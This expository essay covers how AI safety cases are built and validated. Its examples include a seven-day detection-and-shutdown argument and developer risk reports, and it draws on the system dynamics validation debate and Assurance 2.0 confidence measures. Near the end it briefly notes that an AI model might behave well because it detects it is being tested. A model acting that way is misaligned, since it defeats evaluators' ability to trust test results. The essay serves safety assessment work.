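# How safety cases for AI systems should be validated, and what numbers can contribute

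## What a safety case is and what it means to validate one

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write safety cases to show that they have understood the dangers and dealt with them. Since about 2024, researchers and developers have applied the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Validating a safety case means judging whether it is good enough for the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release a model to the public.

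A safety case must explain why a developer's procedures and results, taken together, make a system's risk acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with a checklist of good practices and with a bare collection of relevant information. A developer could follow every recommended procedure and still release something dangerous, so a safety case has to address the outcome. Its writers bear the burden of proof, and readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

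### The parts of a case

A safety case exists to establish a top-level claim about safety, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test such a claim directly, so the writers break it into narrower and narrower sub-claims until they reach ones that somebody can check. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks its argument down to the claim that a model did not outscore a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. The writers support these lowest-level claims with evidence, which can be an evaluation result, an expert's opinion, an audit or a mathematical proof.

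A side-claim (some writers say "warrant") is a stated reason why the sub-claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim above them. If a safety case splits cyber risk into kinds of attack, it needs a side-claim that the list is complete. If it uses a score on test tasks as a stand-in for real hacking ability, it needs a side-claim that the tasks resemble real hacking. People leave such assumptions unspoken in ordinary argument, but writing them down shows a reviewer which ones to challenge.

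A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, a system may have passed a test that measured something other than what the claim is about. The developer can answer a defeater, or change the system or the argument to remove it. Someone then has to openly accept the risk from any residual doubt.

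Finally, a case has a stated context, the conditions under which the argument holds. These include who can use the model, how they access it and what safeguards are in place. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, and the argument allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. Once the model has improved by more than that, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one.

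### From Windscale to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries followed after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Defence and aviation also use safety cases, and the most widely cited definition comes from a UK defence standard. Regulators use this approach because detailed rules lag behind changing technology. The regulator sets a goal, and the people who build and run the system argue that they have met it.

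Safety cases have been used for six decades, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are effective, although practitioners mostly believe they are. Habli and colleagues say more bluntly that industries adopt them on face validity. A safety case can also decay into a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, as the official review showed after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

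Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases into AI governance. Buhl and colleagues explained what the cases could do for companies and regulators, and Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its staff helped write the template by Goemans and colleagues.

Some specialists in older industries think that AI safety cases have adopted the name without the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases justify a finished model at the moment of release, when a safety case should follow a system from design to decommissioning. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they pass flight tests. The early AI papers are open to this criticism, though Goemans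 and colleagues deliberately covered only release decisions and said that earlier decisions matter too.

### A small example: shutdown within seven days

The template by Goemans and colleagues sets out an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. It concerns misuse of a model for cyberattacks, and it divides these into conventional attacks and novel ones. Evaluators can test a model on conventional attacks. Nobody can test it on a kind of attack that no one has thought of yet, so for novel attacks the template relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and switching the model off if need be. (Oddly for an inability argument, this branch contains no evidence about what the model can do.)

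Feakins and colleagues complain that the template hangs this evidence straight onto the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already filled in some of the missing steps. Their details are hypothetical, and they do not offer the result as a strong argument, but it is small enough to take apart. The central claim is that it takes at most seven days to detect a novel type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims support it:

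- Detection: incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- Shutdown: the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

The times of one, five and one add up to seven only if the three activities follow one another without delay, so the argument includes a side-claim that they do. Each sub-claim also has its own evidence and side-claim. For shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test represents real-world conditions.

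Barrett and colleagues challenge this last step with a defeater, namely evidence that the company will not follow the protocol under pressure. The defeater is compatible with the test result, since staff may well have switched the model off promptly in a drill. In a real emergency, however, they would be withdrawing a product that earns money, perhaps on incomplete information, and Goemans and colleagues had already noted that developers have strong incentives against doing so.

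### Three questions for a validator

*Does the conclusion follow from the premises?* Barrett and colleagues treat the seven-day argument, with the no-delay side-claim included, as logically valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Whether it is valid depends on how one reads the shutdown sub-claim, which starts a one-day clock when the top-level claim becomes false. Read literally, that could be the moment the new attack type appears, which leaves no time for five days of revision. The natural fix is to start the clock when the revised safety case shows the claim to be false, but the argument then needs another side-claim, that the revision will reach the right conclusion. If a team spends five days revising the case and wrongly concludes that the top-level claim still holds, it will not shut the system down.

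*Does the evidence support the premises?* An argument can be logically valid even if nobody has good reason to believe its premises. The detection sub-claim may have this problem. Barrett and colleagues observe that attackers work hard to avoid detection and sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without being detected. A record of catching many attacks quickly is some evidence for the sub-claim, but the sub-claim covers *all* novel attacks, and the record may not include the ones that monitoring missed.

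Validating a safety case includes checking that it concerns the right system, setting and harms, because a case with sound logic and excellent evidence may still be about the wrong thing. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy, so there is no effective way to take the model offline, however well the shutdown protocol has been tested. The harms need the same scrutiny. Seven days matters in this example because of a companion claim that a novel attack will do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the fragment counts only monetary harm; an attack on hospitals could kill people and cost far less. The companion claim also rests on losses from past attacks in the seven days after they were detected, so it leaves out any earlier damage. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category, contextual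 doubt, for uncertainties in a system's surroundings that its developer cannot control.

The word "validation" is confusing because philosophers and engineers use it differently. For philosophers, an argument's validity depends on its form, while verifying a statement means establishing that it is true of the world. Modellers and engineers use the words nearly the other way round. They verify a model by checking that they built it correctly, for example that the code solves the equations it should, and they validate it by asking whether it represents the real system well enough for its purpose. So a philosopher who calls a safety case valid is approving only its logic, while an engineer who does so is endorsing it for use. Judging a safety case is validation in the engineers' sense, and it covers all three questions. The phrase "logical validity" has the philosophers' sense.

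### What AI developers publish, and who reads it

Anthropic publishes its arguments as Risk Reports, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report, the board and an oversight trust receive it, at least 200 employees can read it without redactions, and the public gets a redacted version. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and the redactions are significant, or when the trust requests a review. OpenAI uses the older term, "safety case". In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too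 late. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, that a member of another team must write a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and that each of the senior leaders who review the argument can veto the run. Google DeepMind's safety framework also refers to safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues note.

A risk report resembles a safety case in purpose and often in structure. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists largely of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves as a side-claim, and a list of limitations serves as defeaters. But a safety case concerns one system in one setting and normally comes before a decision, while a risk report covers a company's models as of a certain date, including models already in use. A safety case must also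 show that risk falls below an acceptable level, and Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else has set that level with the benefits already taken into account. In a risk report, the company estimates the risk and itself argues that the benefits justify it. A risk report can therefore find that risk has increased and still succeed. The August report, for example, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (吕, 2026, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*).

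Governments are also starting to read safety cases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes how companies disclose the evidence behind their risk management and public bodies check it. Most of the information still comes from the companies, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out about the Risk Reports. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

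### The dispute

People disagree about how the readers of a safety case should reach a verdict. Some think reviewers should check each statement against logic and data, using a procedure that returns pass or fail. Others think informed people should discuss and weigh the case as a whole, with formal tests as one input. Many on both sides would use numbers, but they disagree about how much numbers can settle.

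A reviewer who checks an argument step by step would not accept the seven-day claim until someone supplies the missing side-claim about revision and deals with the defeater about pressure, because a persuasive discussion can lead a group of experts to miss a gap in the reasoning. A reviewer who prefers to judge the case as a whole would reply that no test can settle whether executives will switch off a profitable product, and that a case can pass every separate check and still address the wrong danger.

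## Two philosophies of validating models of complex systems

Modellers had much the same disagreement decades earlier over system dynamics, a way of simulating companies, cities and economies. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, set out the method in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). A system dynamics model is a set of equations, each describing how one part of a system affects another. In a model of a factory, one equation might describe how fast managers hire when unfilled orders pile up, and another how much the new staff produce. A computer then calculates what the equations imply together, which people are bad at working out in their heads when effects feed back on their causes.

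Critics found such models unscientific. Barlas, a systems engineer, and Carpenter, a philosopher of technology, argued that the critics and Forrester's followers assumed different philosophies of science. They first made this argument in a 1987 conference paper, *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, and then in a 1990 article in the *System Dynamics Review*, *Philosophical roots of model validation*.

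### Forrester and his critics

Forrester held that nobody can say whether a model is valid without saying what it is for. A factory model may be good enough for choosing a hiring policy but useless for predicting next March's orders. He also thought that a model's validity depends on whether its goals are sensible and achievable, which people can only settle by discussion. He argued that any supposedly objective procedure ultimately rests on somebody's judgement that the procedure or its goals are acceptable. In a statistical significance test, one of his examples, somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the choice should depend on what the model is for.

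Ansoff and Slevin (1968), in *An Appreciation of Industrial Dynamics*, meant to be impartial but found little evidence that Forrester had a distinctive theory of how firms behave. According to Barlas and Carpenter, they also complained that validation was subjective because he specified neither a clear criterion of validity nor how closely a model should correspond to reality. Forrester replied the same year that a model can reproduce observed behaviour "for the wrong reasons", and that validation ends in agreement, never in proof. He added that he had never seen a lasting disagreement about validity when people were considering a specific system, a particular model and a clear purpose.

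In *World Dynamics* (1971), Forrester modelled the whole planet. The economist William Nordhaus attacked the book in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data", objecting that "not a single relationship is drawn from empirical studies". Following Naylor and Finger's *Verification of Computer Simulation Models* (1967), he held that a model without empirical validation is void of meaning. Forrester and two colleagues published a long reply. In an interview printed in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus did credit the MIT team with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

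### From confrontation to conversation

A purely statistical model only has to predict well, and its equations don't have to describe causes. System dynamics models are meant to describe causes, so Barlas and Carpenter treat them as theories whose output must fit the data and whose equations must each make sense as an account of how the system works. They then use a short history of philosophy to explain how scientists justify theories.

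The logical empiricists, a movement that grew out of a discussion group in Vienna in the 1920s, hoped to tie every meaningful statement of fact to observations that would verify it. But a theory may be false even when a result it implies occurs, because something else could have produced the same result. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, give the example of someone who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. Finding her at home does not show that it is raining, since she may be working despite good weather. Similarly, reproducing five years of order records does not prove that a factory model is correct.

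Karl Popper's solution was to look for refutations. If a theory implies a result and the result does not occur, it follows logically that the theory is false. Validation could still mean comparing statements with facts, but the comparison could only refute a theory, not confirm it. But a theory hardly ever implies a result by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are further statements about conditions and measurements, to produce a prediction.

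Suppose consultants predict that a new hiring rule will clear a factory's backlog within six months, but a year later the backlog is just as long. They relied on the theory that a larger workforce shrinks the backlog. They also assumed that recruits become fully productive within two months, that orders stay at last year's level, and that the sales office counts unfilled orders the same way throughout. At least one of these four statements must be false, but the failed prediction doesn't show which. The consultants could check the assumption about recruits by measuring what recruits produce, but that check needs its own assumptions, such as that supervisors did not give the recruits the easy jobs.

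Probabilities can help to judge how far a failed prediction counts against the theory and how far against the assumptions. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one assumption, that it is independent of the theory, and that the prediction fails exactly when at least one of the two is false. An analyst who is initially 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption gives the prediction a 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46% chance of failing. If it fails, her probability that the theory is false rises from 10% to 0.10/0.46, or about 22%, and her probability that the assumption is false rises from 40% to about 87%. (The two add up to more than 100% because both may be false.) A colleague who started out 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the assumption will conclude that the theory is probably the false one. Both have reasoned correctly from the same failed prediction. To narrow their disagreement,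 they must either discuss why they started with different probabilities or find a test that bears on only one of the two statements.

W. V. Quine generalized this difficulty, arguing that we test statements against experience as a group. When an observation conflicts with what scientists believe, they can restore consistency in many ways, and they tend to choose the one that changes their other beliefs least. Choosing between revisions means weighing reasons, which people do by arguing with one another.

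Thomas Kuhn then questioned the observations themselves. He argued that the dominant scientific worldview of a period shapes which problems scientists pose, what they notice and what they count as a good answer. If so, there are no neutral facts against which to test a theory. In 1980, the system dynamicist Donella Meadows applied this idea to her own field. She observed that econometricians base their equations on data and judge a model by its predictions, while system dynamicists may derive an equation from conversations with the people involved and want to explain a system's behaviour by its structure, so each school's models look poor by the other's standards.

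Barlas and Carpenter identify two philosophies of validation. In the confrontational one, a model is either true or false, and an honest analyst who follows the right procedure can learn which from the facts. "Confrontational" refers to confronting statements with facts, not to hostility, so a friendly colleague who runs a pass-or-fail test is doing confrontational validation. In the conversational philosophy, models are more or less useful, and confidence in them grows gradually as people discuss them, however fiercely they argue.

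Barlas and Carpenter wanted modellers to keep using formal tests. They wrote that these tests cannot settle whether a model is valid, but are very effective for organising, summarising and communicating information about it. They thought people who see validation as a conversation should be the first to value such tests. They also asked critics to explain which validation tools were weak and what would work better, instead of calling the method "not objective" in general.

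Barlas and Carpenter conclude more than the argument supports. If no test is conclusive, validation must involve some judgement, but it does not follow that validity *is* usefulness. Some critics, such as Ansoff and Slevin, accepted that absolute truth is out of reach but still wanted a stated criterion. One can also accept every step from Popper to Kuhn and still share Nordhaus's worry about equations with no studies behind them, which is the kind of specific objection that Barlas and Carpenter ask for.

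### Structure before behaviour

Barlas later developed formal tests himself. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, put them in an order, and he kept the same division in a better-known 1996 article. The modeller starts with direct tests of structure, comparing each equation with what people know about the real system without running the model. For example, the factory equation must give no output when there are no staff. The modeller then runs the model to look for faults in its structure, for instance by setting a quantity to an extreme value and asking whether the real system would respond in the same way. The modeller tests how accurately the model reproduces observed patterns, such as trends and cycles, only after gaining enough confidence in its structure. If the structure fails, the modeller must revise it rather than adjust parameters to improve the fit.

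The order matters because a wrong model can still fit the data. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a hypothesis needs only to predict well. In his example, an expert billiard player plays *as if* he were solving equations for the paths of the balls, and it does not matter that he could not solve one on paper. System dynamicists reject this because they want to know what will happen when somebody changes the system, which requires a model with the right causes, or in their slogan, "right behavior for the right reasons". *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws*, by Barlas, describes a match with past behaviour as generally only a weak test.

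Barlas also gives three reasons to distrust significance tests as a way to judge a model. The tests assume independent data, but each value a simulation produces usually depends on the one before. Analysts set the significance cut-off at 5% by habit, whatever the model is for. Most seriously, the test starts from the hypothesis that the model and reality agree, and it gives strong evidence only when it rejects that hypothesis. A modeller hopes for no rejection, but that is weak evidence for the model, because with little data the test will also fail to reject a bad one.

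### Open systems

Oreskes and colleagues argued differently and reached a harsher conclusion. Regulators wanted assurance about computer models of groundwater and rock, especially for the nuclear waste repository proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes and colleagues replied that nobody can verify such a model, if verifying means showing that it is true. Verification in that sense is possible only in a closed system, where people have independently established that every component is correct. A mathematical proof is such a system, and an algorithm inside a program may be one too. A model of an aquifer is not, because it relies on porosity figures for rock that nobody has fully sampled, averages over details smaller than its grid, and is checked against measurements that themselves depend on assumptions about instruments.

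Success is then harder to interpret than failure. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out, often undetectably. Testing a model on separate data stops being an independent check once the model is tuned to fit those data too. Hydrologists tuned a model on half of their data and "verified" it on the other half, but the second comparison usually went badly, so they tuned the model again. Oreskes and colleagues say that such a model has "forced empirical adequacy", a term they contrast with "verified".

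They also had evidence from past predictions. Hydrologists had gone back to old groundwater models, some of which had matched past data well, and compared their forecasts with what happened. One review covered only five such studies, but people had trusted the models in them, and none had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee.

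Oreskes and colleagues defend Popper's asymmetry, that a theory can in principle be proved false but not proved true. They also hold that data can confirm a model to a degree, and that varied data confirm it better, so they are not relativists. But they object to the word "validation", even in the mild sense that Barlas and Carpenter give it. One team working on nuclear waste had written that models can never be validated and that validation is therefore "a process of building confidence in models". Oreskes and colleagues found this almost incomprehensible. They preferred to grade a model's performance as excellent, good, fair or poor, because calling a model "valid" encourages people to claim success and stop looking.

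### A middle path, and what modellers believe

Kleindorfer, O'Neill and Ganeshan (1998), in *Validation in Simulation*, looked for a position between the two philosophies. They noticed doubt and even anxiety among modellers about the correct way to validate, and blamed the belief that a model is worthless unless it is proved. They argued that no algorithm can decide whether a model is warranted, but that this does not make all opinions equally good. In their view, modellers may use any reasonable means to make a model credible, and have a professional and ethical duty to argue for it responsibly. They compared this to a court case, where the prosecution must establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt but need not prove it absolutely.

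Saam (2019), in *Understanding Simulation Validation*, finds the approach of Kleindorfer et al. too vague to help anyone. They recommend dialogue, judgement and practical discourse without saying which suits which problem, and they would let everyone with an interest in the outcome take part without explaining what relevant knowledge each person has. Saam points out that a hydrologist validating a groundwater model applies the best current techniques and compares errors, and has little use for a philosophical dialogue. Saam accepts that modellers should be free to use any reasonable means, but thinks that other philosophies support that claim too.

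Modellers mostly don't choose between the two philosophies. Eker, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models*, surveyed 164 researchers and policy analysts who work with models of energy, water, ecosystems and the like. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that usefulness is the most important criterion of validity, and 67% agreed that the most important criterion is how well the model represents reality. Most agreed with both statements, though two different criteria cannot each be the most important. Some respondents may have been approving of two good qualities rather than ranking them. Or they may think, reasonably, that a model is useful because it represents reality well.

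Forty-one per cent of respondents took a match with past data as strong evidence that a model will project the future accurately, and 33% disagreed. Eker and colleagues also ran a text analysis of published validation studies, which showed a widespread focus on data and prediction and little sign of methods that involve the people affected. Surprisingly, most people who use models but do not build them were neutral or disagreed that usefulness comes first, though one would expect them to care about it most. Eker and colleagues mention an older explanation, that users know less about the limits of models and so demand more accuracy. If that is right, the people whom the conversation is supposed to convince are the least able to question what they hear.

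### Is validity then a matter of opinion?

The usual objection to the conversational view is that it makes validity depend on who is talking. *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, by Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen, reports a version of this objection from the operations researcher Saul Gass, who argued that confidence is a property of a particular user and not of the model. If validity is confidence, then a model has as many degrees of validity as it has users, and Pala and colleagues ask whether a model with no users has any. Its builders can't supply the missing confidence, because they would be judging the model by the same beliefs that went into it. Some system dynamicists have invited the objection. Two of them wrote that if a study gives people the feeling of new insight, the model "can hardly be judged invalid", but bad models give people that feeling too.

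Forrester replied that the critics also rely on judgement. They choose a significance level, a data set and a measure of fit, and no test can settle those choices. That is true, but it does not show that both sides' judgements are equally open to correction. An analyst who announces a cut-off before seeing the results cannot move it afterwards, even though the cut-off is arbitrary.

Barlas's structure tests are a better answer. They give the conversation rules by which a critic can refute a system dynamics model, by showing that one equation conflicts with a known cause, however well the output fits and however pleased the client is. Jurors in a court also use judgement, but they hear an opposing side, have no stake in the verdict, and apply a burden of proof that they did not set. A consultant and a satisfied client have none of these safeguards. Forrester's experience that disagreements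 never last is therefore weak evidence, since a modeller and client who share a purpose already agree on most things. Outsiders continued to disagree. In the 1975 RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, for example, Allen concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows generally overstated the case for their world model.

Tying validity to purpose risks letting people adjust the purpose to suit the model. Oreskes and colleagues discuss a hydrologist who suggested that if no model can meet a performance standard, one should change the standard to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". They ask who decides what is acceptable. The conversational view doesn't settle this in general, and neither does a formal test, which begins only after somebody has set the standard.

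### How far this carries over to safety cases

Barlas and Carpenter wrote about simulation models and never discussed safety cases, so any lesson for AI is an inference from their work. Oreskes and colleagues come a little closer. The nuclear waste models they discuss were used to justify the safety of a site, and they remark in passing that their points about open systems are no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models.

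A safety case contains models, in the broad sense of simplified accounts of how things work. The example of shutdown within seven days includes models of how attackers behave, how quickly monitoring catches them and how a company acts under pressure. These all concern open systems, so evidence can confirm them only by degrees. The side-claims in a case serve as auxiliary assumptions, and because they are written down, some failures are easy to diagnose. If an AI model stayed online for twelve days after a novel attack, the timestamps would show whether detection, revision or shutdown had overrun. Other failures would be as hard to diagnose as the factory's backlog. Suppose an AI model that scored below a cybersecurity apprentice on test tasks later helps someone carry out a serious attack. The tasks may have been unlike real hacking, the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability,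 or the attackers may have had better tools. Barlas's third objection to significance tests also applies, because the developer hopes to find no dangerous capability, and a small or careless test will easily produce that result.

Safety cases also differ from system dynamics models. A group of modellers can agree that a model is fairly useful and keep improving it, but a developer has to release a system or hold it back. System dynamicists learn whether a model is useful by using it, but with a safety case that kind of learning may come after the harm. Barlas and Carpenter cite two writers on policy models who observe that a businessman will happily buy an imperfect model at a known price. He bears much of the loss if it misleads him, which gives him a reason to ask hard questions. Much of the loss from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who had no part in the decision to release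 it. A safety case also has to be accurate to be useful, because one that wrongly reassures its readers is worse than none.

People who write safety cases usually want a particular answer. Oreskes and colleagues saw this in nuclear waste, where one group defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations. They warn that scientists should be suspicious when asked to validate a predetermined result. In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, Oreskes (1998) added that regulators were increasingly asking scientists to attest to the reliability of models used in public policy. A company that writes a safety case for a product it hopes to sell faces the same kind of pressure. In an open-ended discussion, it also has the most information and the most practice in making the argument.

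The systems themselves also differ. Testing can disturb an aquifer, since closely spaced drill holes may change how water flows through the rock. But an AI model, unlike rock, might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would then not reveal the error. The debate over system dynamics does not prepare a reviewer for this, although Barlas's insistence on asking *why* a system behaves well is a sensible place to start.

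Safety cases differ from simulation models in a way that favours the formal side. A simulation model is open nearly all the way through, whereas a safety case is an argument, and the step from its stated premises to its conclusion can be closed in the sense that Oreskes and colleagues require, although the premises remain open. A reviewer can show whether the conclusion follows without knowing anything about attackers or executives. Methods such as Assurance 2.0, which has reviewers check the logic of a case separately from its evidence, use this property.

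## The case for checking logic and evidence step by step

Assurance 2.0 is one of the most developed methods for checking a safety case step by step. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after decades of work on critical computer systems. They usually write "assurance case", a broader term that also covers security and other critical properties. They think the main dangers in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.

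If a reader shows that one step in a safety case relies on an unsupported assumption, the developer has to support it, change the argument or admit the gap, however persuasive the rest of the case is. Anyone else can check the same step and see whether she was right. If she says only that a 300-page safety case is unconvincing, she gives the developer nothing to fix, and her colleagues can outvote her.

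### Making every step deductive

Many safety cases contain inductive steps, in which the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive, that is, logically valid, wherever possible. They argue that in an inductive step, something unstated could make the claim false even though every sub-claim is true. To make the step deductive, whoever writes the case has to add a premise that rules this out, which makes the doubt explicit.

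Barrett and colleagues follow the method in using only two rules of inference. Conjunction introduction lets a reviewer who accepts several claims separately accept them all together. Modus ponens lets a reviewer who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, accept B. In the example of shutdown within seven days, the reviewer first joins the three sub-claims, and the no-delay side-claim then allows the inference to seven days. Every step has the same form:

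(side-claim and all sub-claims) → claim above them

Authors do harder reasoning, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, outside the argument and include it as evidence. They can also use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with one that is easier to assess, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a value, and attaching evidence.

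The logic is simple enough for software to check. The program confirms that the argument has a single top-level claim, that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption, and that each step delivers exactly the claim that the next step uses. Two people who run this check on the same case will get the same answer. But the program does not interpret the claims. Barrett and colleagues warn that "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from a model, may have a stricter meaning near the top of a case than lower down. Catching that takes a reader who understands the words, so less of the method is repeatable than it first appears. Reviewers can still disagree about whether the premises are true, but they will know which premise they disagree about.

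Anyone can also make a bad argument logically valid by adding the side-claim "if all of the above is true, the system is safe". The side-claim then needs to be justified, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want specialists to do most of that work separately. In an example they take from a tutorial by Holloway, a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver, and gets four sub-claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Whether those four are enough depends on research into how young men drive, which the father is in no position to assess. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts write up that research as a "theory", which others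 can review once and reuse. The father would then only have to check that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize this style of argument, because everyday arguments do not work that way. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride", since they are not trying to describe everyday arguments. They accept that authors will not always manage a deductive step, especially early in a project. Authors can then add a side-claim that reads "something missing here". It makes the step formally valid but has no evidence behind it, so every reader can see the gap.

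### Weighing the evidence

Logic cannot show that a premise is true, and the most basic premises of a safety case come from tests and observations. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a measurement from the useful claim drawn from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It counted bullet holes in planes returning from combat and found more per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11), which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the data left out the planes that had not come back, including those with badly damaged engines, so the places with few holes were the ones to protect. A developer who goes from "the model failed our hacking tasks" to "the model cannot hack" makes a similar jump and has to justify it separately.

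Reviewers then judge whether the evidence is weighty enough. If it is, they treat the useful claim as true for the purposes of the logic. An obvious measure is P(C|E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E, but this may be high only because the reviewer already believed the claim. Confirmation measures are formulas for how much the evidence supports the claim. Three of them are:

- Keynes's measure: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
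- Eells's measure: P(C|E) − P(C)
- Good's measure: log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence came in. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes during the war. On all three measures, a positive score means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative score means it counts against the claim.

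Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed a set of test tasks. Say the model would fail with probability 0.9 if the claim is true, and with probability 0.3 if the claim is false, because the testers may not draw out its full ability. A reviewer with a prior of 0.5 then calculates:

P(C|E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

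The table adds two colleagues, one who was nearly convinced beforehand and one who thought the claim almost certainly false.

| Probability before | Probability after | Eells (difference) | Keynes (log to base 10) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 3 |

All three reviewers saw the same test result. The second is now 98% sure, but she was 95% sure before the test, so a developer who quotes the 98% as a result of testing is mostly quoting her earlier opinion. The likelihood ratio is 3 whatever a reviewer believed beforehand, and to estimate it, reviewers have to ask how probable the same result would have been if the model were dangerous. If that probability is 0.9 rather than 0.3, the ratio is 1 and the result is not evidence either way.

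Keynes's measure can be low even when evidence is strong, so it can disagree with the other measures Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to consider. They expect all the measures to agree in such cases. A probability cannot exceed 1, so Keynes's measure cannot exceed log [1/P(C)], which is 0.30 for a prior of 0.5 and only 0.02 for a prior of 0.95. No evidence could give the second reviewer as high a score as the third gets from this middling test. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an expert moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) and scores 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm", although it is close to the maximum for that prior and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. A fixed pass mark on Keynes's measure would penalise claims that were plausible to begin with.

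However, they set no pass mark, as Barrett and colleagues note, and warn against making the numbers a rigid criterion. Mostly they want reviewers to use the ideas informally. In one example, a developer uses a program to judge whether test results are correct, and offers evidence that the program worked well on the previous version of a system. A reviewer asks whether the requirements have changed since then and learns that they have, a little. The old results don't bear on the changed requirements, so the developer would have got them whether or not the program is sound for the new version. The reviewer can therefore see, without estimating any probabilities, that they are not evidence that it is sound.

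The same reasoning applies to a second piece of evidence. A model that has failed one set of tasks will probably fail a similar set whether or not the claim is true, so the second failure adds little. Suppose instead that a different kind of test also had a likelihood ratio of 3, and that once we know whether the claim is true, its result doesn't depend on the first. Together, the two tests would have a ratio of 9 and raise the first reviewer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking for different kinds of evidence before collecting more of the same.

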